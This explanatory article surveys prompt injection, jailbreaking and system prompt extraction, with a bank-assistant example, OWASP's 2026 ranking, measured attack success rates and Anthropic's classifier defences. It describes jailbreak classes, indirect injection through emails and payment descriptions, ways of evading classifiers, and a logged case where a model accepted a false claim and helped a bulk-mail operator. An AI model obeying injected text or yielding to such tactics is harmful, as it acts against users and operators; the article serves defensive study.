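# Prompt injection, jailbreaking and system prompt extraction: how model endpoints and AI gateways are tested

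## What are prompt injection, jailbreaking and system prompt extraction?

Prompt injection, jailbreaking and system prompt extraction are three kinds of attack on software that uses a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt injection makes the model follow instructions that the organisation running the software never authorised. A jailbreak makes it produce something that its safety training or usage policy forbids. System prompt extraction makes it reveal the organisation's instructions to the model, which users normally can't see. In all three, the attacker only has to get text, or sometimes an image or a sound file, to the model, and doesn't need to break into a server.

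Companies look for these weaknesses with scanners, which are programs that send a model many test attacks and score its responses. Some also route their traffic through an AI gateway, which can block suspicious messages.

### How an application builds the model's input

A customer sees a chat, but behind it a program assembles a long text from scratch for each request. A bank, for example, might have a support assistant on its website. The bank is the operator, which writes the assistant's instructions and decides what the assistant may do. The model belongs to a different company, the provider, which trained it and runs it on its own machines.

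A customer asks why the bank charged a fee in March. The bank's server builds the model's input, starting with the system prompt. This contains the bank's standing instructions to answer questions about accounts and cards, keep to the published terms, and never mention the limit below which staff refund a fee without asking a manager. The server adds descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as one that reads the customer's recent transactions and one that opens a dispute. It also adds the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model usually retains nothing between requests. Then it searches the bank's help pages and adds the passages that match the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The input also includes the customer's new message.

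The server sends all of this to the model endpoint, the network address at which the provider's model accepts prompts and returns responses. The first response may be a request to use the transaction tool instead of an answer. In that case, the bank's server runs the lookup, appends the result to the input and calls the endpoint again, and the model can then explain the fee. The customer sees only two messages, and everything else in the input (system prompt, tool descriptions, retrieved pages, configuration) is hidden context.

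The AI gateway is a proxy between the bank's server and the endpoint, so both requests and responses pass through it. It can log the traffic, choose among several models, and run guardrails, which are checks outside the model that allow, block, edit or flag a message. The gateway receives the whole assembled input, not only what the customer typed. The server looks up data in the bank's database by itself, so that lookup doesn't pass through the gateway.

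According to Respan, a vendor of monitoring and testing tools, older software such as a database can distinguish a command from a value, but a language model receives the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results as one stream of tokens (the word fragments that models process), with no enforced boundary of trust between them. Nothing in the stream guarantees that the model will treat the bank's instructions differently from a stranger's words.

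### Three attacks on one assistant

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In the direct form, the user types the malicious text. A customer might word a message so that the assistant ignores the bank's rules and opens disputes that the bank would not have allowed. In the indirect form, the text is inside something the model reads while doing its job. A dishonest merchant could plant it in the description of a payment. When an innocent customer asks about that payment, the transaction tool fetches the description, and the assistant follows the merchant's instructions while it has access to the customer's account. The customer is the victim and may never see the planted text.

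A prompt injection can happen without an attacker. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, describes a company that puts an instruction in a job advertisement to expose applications written by AI. An applicant unaware of this asks a model to polish a résumé for the job, and the model follows the instruction.

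Jailbreaking targets a different rule. Suppose a customer gets the bank's assistant to explain how to forge identity papers. The provider trained the model to refuse such requests, so the bank didn't need its own rule about forgery and never wrote one. No account data moves and no tool runs. The transcript is embarrassing for the bank, but the same trick might well have worked on the same model outside the bank's application.

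In system prompt extraction, the customer tries to obtain the bank's instructions to the assistant, including the refund limit, the names of the tools and the topics that the assistant avoids. These details may be of little use alone, but a customer who knows the refund limit knows what to ask for. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, an article for the network security company Akamai, reports that attackers increasingly map an application's logic, its tool descriptions and the limits of its guardrails before they attack.

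| Attack | Who supplies the text | Whose rule it breaks | What the attacker gains | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator's | Behaviour the operator did not authorise | A customer obtains disputes that the bank's rules exclude |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, through content the model reads | The operator's, often at the user's expense | Control over what the assistant does for someone else | A merchant's payment description steers the assistant |
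| Jailbreaking | Usually the user | The provider's safety training or usage policy | Forbidden content | The assistant explains how to forge papers |
| System prompt extraction | Usually the user | The operator's wish for confidentiality | Knowledge of the hidden instructions | A customer learns the refund limit |

These categories overlap because "injection" refers to a method, "jailbreaking" to the kind of rule being broken and "extraction" to a result. A customer who uses a direct injection to obtain the system prompt has carried out both an injection and an extraction with one message. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats injection and jailbreaking as distinct techniques, but adds that an injection can be used to jailbreak a model and that jailbreaking tactics can help an injection succeed.

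### Is a jailbreak a prompt injection?

Specialists define these terms differently, which affects what a test result means. OWASP's 2025 entry defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. According to Respan, the 2026 edition still treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and classifies it as direct injection.

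Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects to treating it as the same thing as jailbreaking. *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) makes his case, and the note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his two definitions. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that works because the developer joins a trusted prompt to untrusted input, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside the model. He writes that "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection". He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs it.

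The line between prompt injection and jailbreaking has not been obvious even to people who work on them. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts an exchange on X that began when the researcher Riley Goodside presented an attack using invisible text and the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was prompt injection. Willison's reply helped change the article author's mind.

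OWASP's grouping of jailbreaking with prompt injection has some merit. Pillar Security, a vendor in the field, concedes that both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input and that a single heading simplifies the taxonomy. Its objection is practical, because buyers meet products that promise "prompt injection protection" without learning whether that covers jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some mixture.

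Willison's test is not enough to distinguish injection from jailbreaking in a deployed assistant. The bank's server joins every customer message to the system prompt, including the request about forged papers, so the classification has to depend on what the attack targets. Resistance to injection also depends partly on the model, not only on the application, because providers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text from elsewhere.

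The distinction is useful for testing, though. If a scanner sends its attacks straight to the provider's endpoint, with no system prompt or documents, it cannot find a prompt injection by Willison's definition, because there is no trusted text to override. Any attack that succeeds is a jailbreak. Under OWASP's definition, the same finding is reported as "LLM01 Prompt Injection", and a reader at the bank could easily mistake it for evidence that someone had tested the assistant against hostile payment descriptions. That test requires the bank's application, or at least a stand-in with a system prompt and a channel for outside content.

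Combining the results for different kinds of attack can also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scan tries 200 jailbreaks, of which 4 succeed, and 20 indirect injections, of which 10 succeed. The attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attacks tried) is 2% for the jailbreaks and 50% for the injections. The combined rate is 14 out of 220, or about 6%, which is not close to the rate for injections, so a bank that saw only this figure could miss the problem it should worry about.

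The remedies differ too, and OWASP's own 2025 text comes close to Willison's view on this. It tells developers that safeguards in the system prompt and in input handling can reduce injection, while preventing jailbreaks takes continuing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. The bank can add those safeguards, but the updates are mostly the provider's job. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, from the maker of a widely used scanner, accordingly sets up separate tests for jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection and the misuse of tools. It goes too far in saying that injection attacks the application and "not the model", but separate results for the four tests are more useful to the bank than one combined result.

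### OWASP's 2026 ranking

Scanners and auditors label their findings with the categories in OWASP's list. The current edition, the *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, is dated August 3 (OWASP, 2026). *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security testing company Invicti, details the ranks and the changes.

| 2026 rank | Category | What it covers | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
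| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data that reaches an unauthorised channel | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | More tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | Compromised models, data or components from outside | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with training or retrieval data | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Requests that run up costs or exhaust capacity | 10 |
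| 7 | Misinformation | False output that people or programs act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Disclosure of anything in the hidden context | 7, as System Prompt Leakage |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search behind retrieval | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Model output that other software uses unchecked | 5 |

The new name in eighth place broadens what counts as a leak. In the bank example, "System Prompt Leakage" referred to the standing instructions, while "Hidden Context Exposure" also covers the description of the dispute tool, policy text fetched from an internal store, and anything else in the input that the customer was not meant to see. A scanner that looks only for sentences from the system prompt will miss part of the category. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* rates the severity from informational, if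 the text holds no secrets or security logic, to critical, if it holds a password or the application relies on secrecy to decide who may do what. OWASP advises assuming that attackers can discover all of the hidden context.

A scan report has to name the edition of the OWASP list it uses, because the same label can mean different things in different editions. "LLM06" meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and now means Unbounded Consumption. The confusion is likely to last a while, because DeepStrike, a penetration testing firm, found that OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026.

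OWASP made a bigger change to how it ranks the entries. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. This time, ReversingLabs reports, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. The classifiers sorted 6,639 incidents, and the other 1,075, about 14%, were excluded because they lacked enough detail. The practitioners' vote then counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders chose this weighting so that a single noisy year of data would not overturn a consensus, though a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data differ widely. Misinformation, for example, rose from ninth to seventh because it ranked near the top in the incident data, although voters had placed it near the bottom.

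Prompt injection shows the opposite gap. Voters ranked it first, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten. OWASP calls the cause a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the explanation: "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

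That may be right, but a low count cannot establish it. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many customers share, and a bank that finds an injection in its own assistant has little reason to report it publicly, so there could be few records however good or bad the defences are. The classifiers may also have sorted incidents by harm rather than method, which would have put injections in other rows of the table. An indirect injection that leaks account data could plausibly count as Sensitive Information Disclosure, and one that triggers an unwanted payment as Excessive Agency. Criminals may also have found easier ways to steal so far.

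The explanation is a little hard to reconcile with what Steve Wilson, the founder of the list, told ReversingLabs, which is that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The two statements can both be true if the protection comes from controls around the model, but the incident data do not measure those controls. Injection's first place does not depend on the defence effect, because the practitioner vote carried three-quarters of the weight and was enough to keep it there. Testing OWASP's explanation would require data on how many injections attackers attempt against working systems, how many fail, and whether well-defended applications suffer fewer injections than poorly defended ones.

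## How does prompt injection work, and how often does it succeed?

Prompt injection works because the model receives the bank's instructions and everyone else's text in the same stream of tokens and processes all of it with the same calculation.

### One sequence of tokens

The bank's server sends its request as a list of messages, each with a label such as "system", "user" or "tool". The provider's software joins the messages into a single text, puts a special marker at the start of each turn, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. From the resulting sequence x₁, …, xₜ, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats this until the response is complete. The system prompt, the customer's question and the merchant's description are all part of this sequence, and any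 of them can change the probabilities despite their separate labels.

The role markers are tokens too. They affect the output only because training included many examples in which text after a system marker set the assistant's behaviour and text after a tool marker supplied facts. A provider can stop outsiders from forging the markers, so that the merchant's description always appears inside a tool turn, but the model may still follow an instruction it finds there.

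Training the model to ignore every instruction in retrieved text would not work either, because the model should follow some of them. For example, a customer may ask the assistant to dispute a charge by following the steps on a help page. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on the context, and the attacker writes part of that context.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name. The application sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database always treats that text as a value and never as part of the command. Language models have no equivalent fix, although David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that many security professionals expect one. A model doesn't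 separate instructions from data, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". David C recommends thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks that nobody may ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

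A model with no enforced boundary is not guaranteed to resist attacks, but it could still resist nearly all of them in practice. How often attacks succeed therefore has to be measured.

### From a planted email to a tool call

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario that shows the whole path of an indirect injection. An attacker sends the victim an email that looks like marketing but contains instructions for an AI assistant. Later, the victim asks the assistant to check for urgent messages. The program around the model uses the email tool to fetch the inbox, and the attacker's email enters the model's input along with the other messages.

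The model now generates its next output from a sequence that contains both the victim's request and the attacker's instructions. If the attack works, that output is another tool request, to mark an email about a contract deadline as read. The program carries it out because the victim has given the assistant access to the mailbox and the request has the same form as any other. The final response summarizes the inbox but leaves out the deadline.

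The same attack can work through a document store. If an attacker can edit one of the bank's help pages, a customer's question on that subject will add the page to the model's input, and the attack can then proceed as it did with the email. A log of tool calls would show the extra step, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

If the assistant had no tools, the attacker could still spoil the summary, but couldn't touch the mailbox. David C advises developers to assume that, once a model can act, an injection could at worst do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Anthropic points out that an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions) in a web browser can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach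 to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the victim may not need to ask for anything. For example, an assistant that sorts mail as it arrives would process a planted message.

Testing only through the chat box misses all of this, and direct and indirect attacks can succeed at very different rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones, a rate roughly 75 times as high.

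People attacking by hand also succeeded more often with indirect attacks than with direct ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a public competition in which participants tried to make AI agents break their operators' policies. For breaches of confidentiality, 7.8% of direct attacks and 29.8% of indirect attacks succeeded. For prohibited content, the rates were 4.8% and 15.9%. Different scenarios may account for some of the difference, but a bank that tested only its chat box would have tested only direct attacks, which succeeded less often.

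### Training models to rank instructions by source

Model developers have tried to train models to recognize the missing boundary. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the operator's system prompt outranks the user's messages, and both outrank text from tools and documents. They used examples to train a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to respond as though conflicting lower-ranked instructions were absent.

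The bank's assistant should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, because nothing in the system prompt conflicts with that request. It should not give a refund to a customer who declares the refund rules void. If a payment description tells the assistant to open a dispute, the assistant should treat that text only as information about the payment, because payment descriptions have the lowest rank.

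The ranking is a learned tendency, so it can fail on wording unlike the training examples. Developers have since added automatically generated attacks to the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, describes this approach and classes direct injections as violations of the instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's own tests, 0.01% of direct injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra. The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

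Training a model to resist injection does not guarantee a strong result, though. Meta trained SecAlign 70B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), specifically for this purpose. In their competition, Dziemian and colleagues found the open-weight models, including SecAlign, generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

### What the public competitions found

Competitions have produced the largest collections of attacks. In the one described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. But with a selected set of the best attacks, a single query made models violate 20% to 60% of the policies tested, and with ten queries the rate approached 100% for most models.

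Dziemian and colleagues report a competition that focused on indirect injection, with 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final response showed no sign of it. The setup had no separate guardrail between the planted text and the model, and most of the 13 models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

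The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, again about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents with tools (4.8%) than against computer-use agents (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%).

The 0.5% figure understates the chance that a determined attacker gets through. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The denominator also includes a lot of trial and error. Participants could watch an attack play out before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 of their attempts, and about 13% of those succeeded.

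Requiring concealment also lowers the measured success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only around half of those cases also passed the concealment check on the final response. A bank would care about the unauthorised dispute whether or not the assistant mentioned it afterwards.

In other respects the design favoured the attackers. They could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to find out or guess which tools the bank's assistant has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because the concealment rule and counting trial-and-error attempts in the denominator could both make the measured rate lower than the true one.

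The successful attacks also transferred between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. One participant's template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of those that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. A set of test attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

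More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and scores on a difficult science test was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than the model's general ability.

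### How current models score

All of those models are now out of date. Developers publish newer figures in their system cards, but these are hard to compare because each depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, what the agent is doing and which defences are on.

Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when the attacker can make many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a set of very strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan, which also ran the 2026 competition. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The figure for ten is close to the measured rate, but the figure for a hundred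 is far too high, probably because the attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. The single-attempt rate is also about nine times the 0.5% measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, because these attacks were selected for their strength.

The setting and the defences matter just as much. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment with no added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

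Success rates reported "with safeguards" can also depend heavily on which safeguards were used. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

The table gives figures for newer models. The GPT-6 Astra figures on OpenAI's and Gray Swan's attacks come from OpenAI, and the Claude Opus 5 figures on the browser and Gray Swan tests come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The enterprise results come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security vendor PromptArmor in which agents do long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks planted in the material. The benchmark's "k=5" presumably means five runs of each case.

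| Model | Test | Attempts | Defences on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per query | Unspecified | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks | 15 per scenario | Safeguards enabled | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's selected attacks | 15 | Unspecified | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Unspecified | Unspecified | 0% |
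| Gemini 4 Carbon | Enterprise tasks | k=5 | Unspecified | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Enterprise tasks | k=5 | Unspecified | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Enterprise tasks | k=5 | Unspecified | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Enterprise tasks | k=5 | Unspecified | 10.0% (±4.2) |

Prompt injection attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeed 0.21%, 7.6% or 8.5% of the time, depending on the test. The ranking of models also varies by test. Claude Opus 5 did better than GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's attacks and slightly worse on the enterprise tasks, though their margins of error overlap on the latter. These results give buyers little basis for choosing between the two on injection resistance.

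The improvement over time is much clearer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, had rates of 3.77%, 27.0% and 33.3% on the same three tests. The rate fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own attacks, which come from the same automated attacker that the company uses in training, and three- to fourfold on the outside tests. The smaller falls are probably a better guide to what a new attacker would face.

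No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, but that isn't enough to support The Decoder's suggestion that the model may have solved injection in browsers. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers can also look for attacks outside the sample. Still, the result is a large improvement on the Claude models of late 2025, and Anthropic lists resistance to injection as the biggest safety gain for Opus 5 as an agent.

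Weaker models are also in use. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the 21 models that PromptArmor first tested, and in 91.4% of cases for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor sells services in this field and set out to build attacks that work on the strongest models, so its rates are not estimates of everyday risk, but they do show that the choice of model can matter a great deal.

Older benchmarks measure such differences poorly. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, tests indirect injection against agents with tools, but Dziemian and colleagues note that it doesn't cover coding or computer use and isn't regularly updated. Fixed sets of attacks also become outdated quickly. OpenAI has retired two of its earlier injection tests because recent models score too well for the results to be informative.

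### Injections on the open web

To see how attackers use prompt injection in practice, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. They first looked for phrases typical of known injections. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject or seemed out of place, and people checked the results. Both checks were needed because most of the initial matches were harmless, often research papers and articles about prompt injection itself.

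Many of the real injections were harmless as well. Some were pranks that told AI assistants to change their tone, and some asked them to add useful context to a summary. Some site owners wanted assistants to recommend their business, and others wanted them to stay away. One page contained an injection meant to lure AI visitors to a second page that never finished loading.

A smaller group of injections was malicious. A few aimed to steal data, and others contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google judged these attempts crude and thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed. Many looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

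Google's scan of archived public web pages found that the number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It counted attempts and did not measure how often assistants obeyed them. Without the underlying counts, it is hard to tell whether the increase was a handful of pages or thousands. The search would also have missed injections with unfamiliar wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. The scan did not cover private channels such as email or the bank's payment descriptions, where a criminal targeting a particular victim would be more likely to plant an injection.

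Even so, the crude attacks on the web fit with OWASP's incident data, in which injection missed the top ten. Google says activity has been low so far because attacks seemed difficult and AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even when an injection worked. It expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. According to David C, SQL injection took a similar course. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks didn't peak until around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and few site owners had dealt with the risk.

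## How does jailbreaking work, and how well do current models resist it?

The bank's assistant normally refuses to explain how to forge identity papers because the provider trained the model to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets the model to answer despite that training.

### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, some of which concerns forgery, poisons and malware. At this stage the model continues any text it receives, dangerous or not. The developer then trains it to act as an assistant. People or other models rate sample responses, and the training makes highly rated responses more probable. The raters favour helpful answers to ordinary requests, and refusals or safe partial answers to dangerous ones. This makes the model less likely to explain forgery when a request resembles the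 dangerous ones in the examples, but it doesn't erase the information about forgery from the model.

A model trained this way can still answer harmful requests, and it can also refuse benign ones. In OpenAI's tests on biology, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of benign requests, twice Sol's 1.1%.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why this training fails. One, which it calls "competing objectives", is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, the attacker might add an instruction about the form of the response that is harmless on its own. The model tends to follow it because training penalised refusing harmless instructions. Once the response has taken that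 form, a refusal may be an unlikely continuation.

The other reason is "mismatched generalisation". The original training text covers far more languages, formats and subjects than the safety examples do, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having been trained to refuse requests like it.

This account is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one but notes that researchers don't yet understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers newer evidence for mismatched generalisation, from experiments that combine techniques a model can resist individually. Together, these techniques can produce a request that the safety training didn't cover.

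If the account is right, more varied safety examples should reduce mismatched generalisation. They can't fully remove the competition between objectives, because a model that refused every borderline instruction would be of little use.

### The public classes of jailbreak

Several well-known classes of jailbreak mainly exploit competing objectives. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character, so that staying in character conflicts with refusing. An attacker can also falsely claim permission, which gives the request an apparently legitimate reason that the model usually cannot check. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with an acceptable request and goes a little further at each turn, so no single message departs much from what the model has already accepted.

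Some jailbreaks disguise a request by putting it in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training didn't cover, a weakness called mismatched generalisation. "Many-shot" jailbreaks fill the input with example exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Models tend to continue patterns in their input, so enough of these examples can outweigh the safety training.

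In an automated search, a program tries many variations of a prompt, without depending on any one weakness. Adaptive versions use the target's responses to guide the next attempt. Because refusal is probabilistic, a long enough search may find wording that the model is unlikely to refuse.

Developers have made much more progress against some of these classes than others. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get help with 7,826 harmful aims, using four families of attack. ("Red-teaming" means testing a system by attacking it.) Three models judged every apparent success by majority vote, which matters because automatic judges make mistakes. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes. Developers may add known disguises to their training data, which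 would explain this pattern, since they can't add wording that a search has yet to find.

### What attackers do in practice

Much simpler methods are often enough for criminals. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), a post by Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, analyses prompt logs that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had left on attackers' machines. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the attackers had exposed the logs by accident and relied mostly on closed models, which are available only through the provider's service.

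Talos found that the attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and it found no sophisticated encoding. They said they owned the equipment, or described the work as a security competition or a "bug bounty", a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Some divided a harmful project into tasks across several sessions and files. One wrote a claim of authorisation into the assistant's persistent memory, so that it applied to every later session.

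In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail platform asked a model whether it was legal to write to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's site. Names in the data contradicted this claim, but the model accepted it without evidence, reversed its assessment and added a justification that the operator hadn't offered.

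A framework called Hephaestus split the work of intrusions among more than a dozen narrowly defined agents, none of which had the whole objective. Its operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused anything.

Talos concludes that guardrails (here including the model's own refusals) gave little protection even when they engaged, but its cases are more mixed. One model repeatedly refused to help an attacker who wanted tools for flooding websites with traffic, though only after it had delivered the basic software. Models asked some novices for proof of authorisation. Another attacker gave up on a model that kept refusing and switched to an "uncensored" one, which complied. The refusals didn't stop that attack, but the first model behaved as its provider intended.

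The post gives no overall success rate, and one calculated from the logs wouldn't be reliable for attackers in general, because the logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and someone who gave up after an early refusal would leave less to find. The logs do show that false claims of permission worked on several platforms in real crimes.

Scans usually test a different kind of attack, which asks for content that is forbidden on its face, either openly or in disguise. A detector then checks whether the response provides it. Many of the requests in the Talos logs, however, would be legitimate if the accompanying claim were true. Talos also found an apparently genuine researcher who was working within the written rules of a bug bounty, and the model was right to help them. A detector that checks only the response cannot distinguish a true claim from a false one. If it scores each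 response separately, it also cannot recognise a project divided into harmless-looking parts. A model could therefore block nearly every disguised request in a scan and still help the people in these logs.

### Classifiers behind the endpoint

Besides relying on the model to refuse, providers run many requests through classifiers, which are separate models that estimate whether a prompt or response is harmful. These classifiers run behind the endpoint and are distinct from any guardrails in the bank's gateway.

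*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. The developers write a "constitution", which lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate harmless and harmful examples, other programs translate, rephrase and disguise them, and the developers train classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the response as the protected model produces it and can stop it at any token.

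A "universal" jailbreak is a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field without being redesigned for each one. Such jailbreaks are especially dangerous for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because a novice would need reliable help at many steps. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence against them, offering up to $15,000 for getting a model to answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

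The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical system, which refused over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. These increases were measured on the second system, not on the prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of human attack.

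*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two gaps in the design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier reading only the response. Both methods can make the model less useful to the attacker. On a difficult science test, two attacks of this general kind cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference between the two results suggests that a better attack might lower the score less.

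The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the final system first screens traffic with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers that model computes while generating text). The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combined the two scores as z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

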